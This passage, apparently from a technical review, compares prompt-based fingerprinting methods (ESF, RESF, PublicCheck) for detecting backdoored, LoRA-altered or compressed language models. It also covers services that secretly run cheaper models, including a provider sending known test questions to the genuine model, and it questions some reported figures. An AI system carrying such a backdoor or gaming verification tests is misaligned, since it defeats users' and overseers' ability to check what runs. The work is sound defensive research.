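| Alteration | ESF, one prompt | ESF, five prompts | RESF, one prompt | RESF, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, all weights | 92.2 | 100 | 89.4 | 100 |
| Backdoor, last three layers | 47.6 | 99.6 | 62.1 | 99.99 |
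| Backdoor, LoRA | 75.0 | 100 | 42.3 | 99.99 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 63.2 | 100 | 45.5 | 99.0 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 81.2 | 100 | 86.4 | 100 |

With five prompts, ESF uses five queries and RESF uses up to 500. Hu and colleagues adapted PublicCheck to this model for comparison, and it detected only 11 to 14 per cent of backdoors.

Some of the five-prompt figures are hard to explain. When the original model samples from its 100 most likely tokens instead of 50, ESF's false-alarm rate is 11.2 per cent with one prompt and 2.8 per cent with five. But ESF raises an alarm if any prompt triggers one, so adding prompts can't lower the rate. Under the same rule, if five randomly chosen RESF prompts each detect the LoRA backdoor 42.3 per cent of the time, together they should detect it about 94 per cent of the time, but the reported rate is 99.99 per cent. RESF's false-alarm rate also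 falls with five prompts, from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent. A test that pooled the answers to all five prompts might both increase detection and reduce false alarms, but the published procedure handles one prompt at a time.

Hoque and colleagues proved that sensitive inputs are always detectable to some degree, and ESF and RESF prompts are conspicuous gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averages about 20 for short ordinary passages, 5,729 for RESF prompts and more than 5 million for ESF prompts. Constraining the meaning of ESF prompts lowered their perplexity to 66, but the detection rate for altered models fell to 27.6 per cent with one prompt and 93.4 per cent with five. Hu and colleagues instead scatter the RESF prompt through 100 tokens of ordinary text, which lowers perplexity to 32.

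### What ordinary answers can't reveal

A customer without special prompts can learn much less. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied services that advertise one language model and secretly run a cheaper one. Earlier classifiers had told different models apart by their writing with about 98 per cent accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to distinguish four models from versions stored at lower precision, it was right 49 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

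Benchmark scores barely changed either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on one exam at full precision and 77.8 per cent when compressed. A statistical comparison of answers worked better on large models, but lost its power to detect the difference when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model.

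ESF detects 8-bit compression, which is the best argument for generated prompts in this setting. However, Cai and colleagues found a problem that could also affect ESF. They set two models to always choose the likeliest token and sent 100 questions to several services. The answers never exactly matched those the same models gave on the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences in software and hardware. PublicCheck's rule that a single changed answer proves tampering would therefore produce false alarms against honest providers. ESF's list of 50 permitted tokens leaves some room for such differences, but its prompts are designed to be sensitive to small numerical changes. The main false-alarm tests of ESF and RESF vary the sampling settings, but not the software that runs the model.

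If the service provides token probabilities and the customer can run a reference copy of the model, these probabilities reveal more than the text does, though even they vary somewhat with software and hardware. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution, and in their test it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3 per cent.

### Which steps of the classifier procedure still apply

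In principle, the reference pool can also be used for models that produce images or text. *CoTSRF* (2025), an ownership test for language models, sends specially written reasoning questions and uses unrelated models as negative examples to learn the protected model's way of reasoning. In *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing*, Hu and Pang train both copied and independent GANs, but their classifier examines ordinary outputs instead of answers to chosen inputs.

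The crossing route and collapsing prompts need only the protected model, as IPGuard's samples do. The screening rules for classifiers would still help, by discarding any prompt on which unrelated models also collapse. But few owners can afford to train a set of large text-to-image models for screening. Most would have to use public ones, which are few and often share training data. Even if a fingerprint raised no false alarms on five unrelated model families, its false-alarm rate could still be 45 per cent, by the formula used for classifiers.

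Assigning one label to derivatives and another to independent models has no direct equivalent when the output is free text or an image, but this approach could be used again where a test restricts the answers. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) gives language models four-option questions, selects those whose answer probabilities shift most after a small change, and compares the direction of the shifts between models.

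The three image methods also have not been tested against model extraction, the hardest case for classifiers. Their tests cover fine-tuning, pruning, lower precision, merging and distillation into faster versions, but not a new network that a thief trains on pictures bought from the service. Such a network would learn a picture the original had memorised only if the thief happened to buy that picture, so collapsing prompts would probably miss many of these copies. CSF might do better, because the new network would also learn the original model's preferences from the purchased pictures.
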